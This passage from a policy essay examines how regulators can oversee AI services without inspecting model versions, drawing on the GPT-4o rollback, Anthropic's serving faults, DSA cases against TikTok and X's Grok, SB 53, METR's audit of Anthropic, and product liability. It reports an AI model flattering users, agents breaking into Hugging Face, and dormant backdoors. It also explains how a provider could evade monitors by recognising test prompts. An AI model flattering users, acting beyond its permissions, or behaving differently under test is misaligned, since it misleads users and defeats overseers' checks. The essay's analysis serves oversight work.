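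In OpenAI's tests before the release, the update did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery in its release process and went ahead. By Sunday, user feedback and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night as a quick fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

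OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. It had also released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, all under the same name. If an auditor had approved GPT-4o that May, OpenAI would since have replaced the approved model several times.

### Anthropic's serving faults

Anthropic took longer to find its serving faults of August and September 2025, partly because they affected only some requests. The first fault, introduced on 5 August, sent requests to the wrong servers. Users began to complain early that month, but the company couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and didn't open an investigation until late August. By then it had introduced two more faults. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and Anthropic removed it after eight days. The company had identified all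 the causes by 12 September, according to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The rate depended heavily on how people reached the model. It peaked at 0.18% of requests to the affected model through Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% through Google's. An inspector who sent 100 independent requests would have had about a 16% chance of reaching a wrong server through Amazon at the peak, and less than a one in 2,000 chance through Google.

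Anthropic reports that the compiler fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on, which also made it hard to find. So a fault can disappear during an inspection even when nobody is trying to hide it. The company's privacy rules also limited its engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the problems harder to reproduce. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve the public.

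### Monitoring between audits

Outsiders can also monitor a service for changes, and doing so has become much cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method of requesting a single token from a service and comparing its probabilities over time. The researchers checked 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Two of the providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

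Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same. In controlled trials, the method scored 0.915 at distinguishing changed models from unchanged ones, while the test by Gao and colleagues scored 0.670. Guessing would score 0.5.

For services that don't return probabilities, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) detects changes by searching for prompts at which the model is almost undecided between two next tokens. Even a tiny change to the model can then shift which token it usually picks, so a few short answers are enough to reveal the change. The paper tests the method on 131 services and reports that it costs a thirtieth as much as alternatives. If a test with an alternative method cost $1, hourly testing would cost $8,760 a year, compared with about $290 for this method.

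These methods detect a change, which may be a new chip or a new model. An hourly test with a 1% false alarm rate would raise about 88 false alarms a year for each unchanged service. A stricter threshold reduces them, but Burnat and Davidson found that it can also delay detection of real problems. A dishonest provider might recognise the same odd prompts arriving every hour and keep the old version to answer them. A monitor that uses the programming interface will miss changes that affect only the app.

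Regulators will also receive figures from providers themselves, since Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them throughout their lifetime. Burnat and Davidson show how a company could make such figures harder to challenge by basing them on fewer users. In their simulation, the auditor accepts a reported rate p, based on n users, if it differs from the true rate by no more than a set tolerance plus

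1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose the pharmacy reports that 10% of its chatbot's answers are wrong when the true figure is 15%, and the tolerance is zero. With 1,000 users, the auditor allows a difference of 1.9 percentage points and rejects the report. With 100 users, it allows 5.9 points and accepts the same false figure. The simplest remedy is to require a minimum number of users.

### Changes that require a new assessment

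The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to complete a conformity assessment before sale, and Article 43(4) requires a new one after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider defined and documented in advance don't count.

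These rules will apply from December 2027 at the earliest. If the pharmacy's chatbot counted as high-risk, a plausible reading would be as follows.

| Change | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| The filter's threshold moves within a range that the original assessment covered | No |
| The servers load a low-precision copy that the assessment did not cover | Only if it affects compliance, for example by making answers less accurate |
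| The chatbot starts deciding which patients need a doctor | Yes, because its purpose has changed |
| An outside search engine changes how it ranks results | Unclear, because the pharmacy did not make the change and may not know about it |

A provider has an incentive to describe its planned changes broadly, as it does with a list of permitted configurations. A certifying body could insist on narrow limits and test the system at those limits, but for most uses on the Act's list of sensitive purposes, the provider assesses its own system.

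General-purpose models don't go through conformity assessments. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, companies that have signed the safety chapter must update their report to the AI Office if they have reason to believe their case for a model's safety no longer holds, for instance because further training or new tools have materially changed what it can do. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. An update like the one to GPT-4o might not have led to a new report, because OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and its evaluations looked good. A regulator monitoring the service directly could at least have asked what had changed.

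## What regulation can do without seeing inside

A regulator that can't establish which version a service is running can still regulate what the service does to people. It can require the provider to assess and reduce risks, publish its safety plans, hire auditors, and compensate people it injures. Supporters argue that this makes inspection unnecessary. If a chatbot tells a patient to take the wrong dose, the running version gave that answer, and the provider is responsible for it whatever version it showed an auditor.

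The approach works only if somebody notices the harm and can prove where it came from. In the main cases so far, some of the best evidence came from inside the companies.

### TikTok's feed

The DSA includes inspection powers, but its main duties for the largest platforms concern results. These platforms must assess the risks their services create, including those from recommendation algorithms, and take effective measures against them. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, concerns both duties.

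The EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in "rabbit holes", where the more someone watches videos about sadness or weight loss, the more of them the feed recommends. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that investigators chose to study videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, because the harm came from repetition. They obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They found that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. One official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

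That remark is good evidence for regulating without inspection, since the Commission could have demanded the algorithm and chose not to rely on it. But the investigators had documents and data that no ordinary researcher could get, and outsiders cannot observe some facts about the feed. Martin also describes an internal TikTok review, obtained by Bloomberg, about a control group of roughly 10% of users. TikTok did not give this group changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. If TikTok chose the group at random, a tester with 20 accounts would have had about an 88% chance of having at least one in it, but could not have known which accounts those were.

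Anyone who reads TikTok's own risk assessment can also find a flaw in it without access to the company's systems. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that TikTok accepted that repeated viewing could harm users, and rated the risk remaining after its safeguards "Medium". Part of its evidence was the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But the safeguard against repetition applies to videos that TikTok leaves up, so counting removals can't show whether that safeguard works.

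TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they misrepresented the platform's architecture, according to Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026). The company can now examine the evidence and reply in writing before the Commission decides on a fine of up to 6% of turnover. If the dispute depends on how the feed works, the Commission may still need access to the algorithm.

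The regulator may also need access to the code to check the remedy. One change it suggests is that TikTok's code stop using viewing time to choose videos. Inspectors could test this from outside with pairs of accounts that like the same videos but linger on different ones. If the two feeds diverge, TikTok is still using viewing time or a close substitute, such as how often a user replays a video. If they don't, TikTok may have complied, or it may have recognised the test accounts.

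### Grok's images

In the last days of 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and the bot posted the results publicly. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine. They used data from a company that collects posts from X, ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts contained sexualised images of women.

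The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, separately took a random sample of 20,000 images and found 101 sexualised images of children. From this it estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 such images. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 18,500 to 27,500.

No one needed Grok's weights or prompts for this. The European Commission opened its case on 26 January 2026, less than three weeks after the period the Times had counted. According to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the platform, and whether X sent it a special risk report before deploying functions with a critical effect on those risks.

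A missing report is much easier to prove than a hidden change to a model. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One report classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok was either part of X or a related system that X had to assess, though X could argue that it was a separate service.

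X and xAI did not respond to the Times. In a public statement, X said it had "zero tolerance for any forms of child sexual exploitation". On 8 January it limited the bot's image tool to paying users, and a week later it said nobody could use the bot's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. These limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Someone counting public posts would have seen the problem shrink but could not have told how much of it had moved to the app.

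### Slow cases and repeated assessments

The Grok case was still undecided on 3 December 2026. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the Commission opened its proceedings against TikTok, which already covered rabbit holes, on 19 February 2024. The Commission therefore took more than two and a half years to reach a preliminary finding in that case.

Even a breach that anyone could see took about as long to punish. The Commission's first DSA fine, €120 million against X in late 2025, followed a two-year investigation and concerned the blue checkmarks beside users' names, among other things. X has asked an EU court to annul the fine, and the US Justice Department applied in September to support the company (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). X also offered remedies, which the Commission accepted in July, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives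 de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

Risk assessments are supposed to prompt action before a fine or even a complaint, but they may achieve little. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that Meta identified the risk of scam advertisements, yet the risk remained largely unchanged over its first four annual assessments. Millions of scam advertisements appeared billions of times in the EU. Meta can still contest the finding.

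These duties are beginning to apply to chatbots that aren't part of a social network. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, so OpenAI will have to assess ChatGPT's risks, as TikTok does for its own service. The pharmacy chain's chatbot has far too few users to qualify.

### What SB 53 makes companies disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new or substantially modified model. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage,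 in a single incident.

Developers also have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A regulator can therefore prove a violation without testing the model, by comparing what a company published with what it knew. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue.

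The difficult part is finding out what the company knew. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as trusting companies to design safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. It argues that this will produce evidence for better rules later. It also says that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the state office that receives the incident reports, so its suggestions should be familiar to both companies and officials.

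Verification is the weaker half of the approach. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits before passing SB 53. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, although they must explain the redactions and keep the originals for five years. The law does not require a developer to prove that the model on its servers is the one it assessed. If a company secretly sold a cheaper model under another name, ordinary consumer law would usually be more useful than SB 53, because the deception would not involve catastrophic risk.

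New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office to oversee them. Neither law would cover the pharmacy chain, which has not trained a model of that size.

### Employees who know

An employee can tell a regulator things that no test of a service would reveal. Bloomberg's report on TikTok's control group relied on a confidential company document. Vergnolle notes that internal documents indicate Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

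Employees may also be the best source on whether a running version matches an audited one, since somebody has to write the routing rule or load the cheaper model. Suppose ten people know about a deception and each has a 5% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95^10 = 40%

in the first year, and 79% over three years. If only two people know, it falls to 26% over three years. A deception that requires many engineers is therefore much riskier for the company than one that a manager can carry out by changing a setting.

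SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents. Developers cannot punish them for reporting catastrophic risks, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. The engineer who maintains the router may not be covered, although California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law.

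### Auditors the company pays

Under Article 37 of the DSA, each of the largest platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor can demand access to all relevant data and premises. It must then issue an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. To protect its independence, it may not charge a fee that depends on the result or audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. A company that rejects a recommendation has to explain why and say what it will do instead.

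These rules deal with obvious bribery, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor. The audit also tends to follow the company's description of its own service. An auditor who checks only whether X managed the risks it listed will not discover that Grok is missing from the list. Meta had to undergo these audits in the years when, according to the Commission, the risk of scam advertisements hardly changed. If the auditors criticised Meta for this, their criticism was not enough to reduce the risk.

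American plans are less developed. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). This carries out a voluntary accord they signed with the White House in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due only on 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know what standards the controls have to meet. The accord will be worth more if the auditors can see live systems and publish unfavourable findings.

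### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has already done an audit of this kind. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing, headcount and AI use, which took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use the company's models for free for the work.

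In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

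The agreement let METR disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Such a term is useful in any audit because readers at least know how much they are taking on trust, which they would not if the auditor had left out the evidence without saying so.

The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private writing. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a more hesitant private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers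 more.

The public statement may well have been true, and a regulator would struggle to punish it under a rule against false statements. But a factor of two mattered to the company's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public version would have had less reason to suspect this.

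Evaluators who rely on voluntary access might soften their findings so that companies invite them back, but there is some evidence against this. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic still gave METR access three months later. Voluntary access can also extend to systems that the law may not cover. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, while lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies to such models.

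Still, the companies can refuse next time, and a reviewer who depends on a company for data will have trouble detecting when the company withholds it. METR also wasn't trying to match any running service to an audited version, so a customer can't learn from its report which weights produced an answer.

### Making secrecy expensive in court

A person injured by an AI service usually has less evidence than any auditor. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, is meant to correct this. It treats software as a product, including software used over a network, and makes the manufacturer liable for injuries caused by a defect without requiring the injured person to prove carelessness.

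Suppose a patient spends a week in hospital after following the pharmacy chatbot's advice on a dose.

1. The patient shows the court a copy of the answer, the current leaflet and the medical records. This has to make the claim plausible, but it need not explain what went wrong inside the chatbot.
2. The court can order the chain to disclose relevant evidence it holds, such as the history of its leaflet store and the logs showing which model answered. It must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets.
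3. If the chain fails to comply, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. The chain can try to prove otherwise, but it now has the burden of doing so.
4. If the chain complies but the evidence is too technical for the patient to prove the case, the court can still presume a defect or its link to the injury, provided that the patient shows it is likely.

A provider that refuses to show its logs can therefore lose the case because it refused. This makes secrecy legally risky, which a duty to publish a safety plan doesn't do. The directive also covers changes made after an audit, because a manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that the defect arose later, in an update it controlled.

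The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. If a hobbyist publishes a model and the pharmacy chain builds a commercial chatbot on it, the patient can sue the chain but not the hobbyist. The directive therefore applies to the company that runs the service, while Article 92 of the AI Act may not.

The directive has gaps, though. It covers injuries, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of personal data files, but not a breach of privacy or discrimination by itself. The preamble also excludes "information" from the definition of a product. The chain might argue that a wrong dose is just bad information, and the patient would reply that the software that produced it was defective. I expect the patient's argument to be stronger for a service built to give medical advice, but no court has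 decided the question.

The disclosure duty also covers only evidence the company has. A provider that keeps no record of which model answered can't hand one over, so it may avoid the presumption that follows a refusal. The patient would then have to rely on the fourth step. Without a separate duty to keep logs, some providers may decide it is safer not to keep them.

### California's suit against OpenAI

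Public authorities can use the courts in a similar way. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI had called the break-in a "warning shot".

The case doesn't depend on a regulator's power to inspect AI models, because each side in an American civil suit can normally demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. To show that the break-in was foreseeable, California will presumably look for earlier tests, internal warnings and decisions about how to isolate the agents. OpenAI can respond that it took reasonable precautions and that nobody could have predicted this behaviour.

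The people suing xAI over Grok need similar evidence. Vergnolle cites accusations that the company trained its model on child abuse images and left out standard safeguards. The training data could settle the first accusation, and a court can order a company to produce that data. The images on X aren't enough, because a model may be able to combine things it learned from lawful pictures.

Both suits began after the harm had occurred. California acted within four months because the break-in had an identifiable victim and OpenAI's agents left traces on another company's systems. If the agents had done the same damage inside OpenAI, the state might never have learned of it.

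### Harms that nobody reports

A provider that sends some questions to a cheaper model may injure people without anyone noticing a pattern. Suppose the pharmacy chain normally receives ten complaints a month about wrong doses. It then sends a third of its night-time questions, or 8.3% of the total, to a model that makes mistakes three times as often. Complaints rise by 16.7%, to an average of 11.7 a month. But the monthly count already varies by about three in either direction by chance, so a regulator using a test with a 5% false alarm rate would need nearly two years of complaints for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

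The other changes to the chatbot vary just as much in how likely anyone is to notice them.

| Change | Who might notice | What the law could do without inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date leaflets | A patient or doctor who sees the wrong dose | Compensate an injured patient |
| A higher temperature | Perhaps nobody, since each wrong dose looks like a separate mistake | Compensate patients who connect their injury to the chatbot |
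| A stricter filter | Users whose questions it refuses | Very little, unless a refusal causes an injury |
| A line favouring the chain's own brand | A consumer group that compares many answers | Punish misleading sales practices |
| A cheaper model at night | A regulator with years of complaints | Punish a false claim about the model, if somebody can prove it |
| A low-precision copy of the weights | Almost nobody | Compensate the rare patient whose answer changed and caused an injury |
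| A patch that stores conversations | An employee, or everyone after a leak | Fine the chain under data protection law |

Larger fines can partly make up for a low chance of detection. If the chain saves €1 million a year with the cheaper model and has a one in 20 chance of being caught each year, the fine has to exceed €20 million before the chain should expect to lose money by using that model. At one in 1,000, the fine would have to exceed €1 billion, which could be more than the chain is worth. Inspection raises the chance of detection, so a regulator can deter the same conduct with a smaller fine that a court might uphold.

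Unlike inspections, outcome rules cover faults that the inspector didn't think to look for. In 2025, users were complaining about Claude's answers weeks before Anthropic opened an investigation. A provider that has to pay for bad results has a reason to listen to such complaints and to search its own systems, which it knows far better than a regulator does.

Lawsuits and complaint counts offer much less protection against a fault that has not yet hurt anyone. A model with a hidden loyalty to one politician may behave normally until an election, and a backdoor may do nothing until someone triggers it. Until then, there is no victim who can sue and there are no complaints to count. A duty to assess risks applies earlier, but the provider may not know about the fault, or may have put it there.
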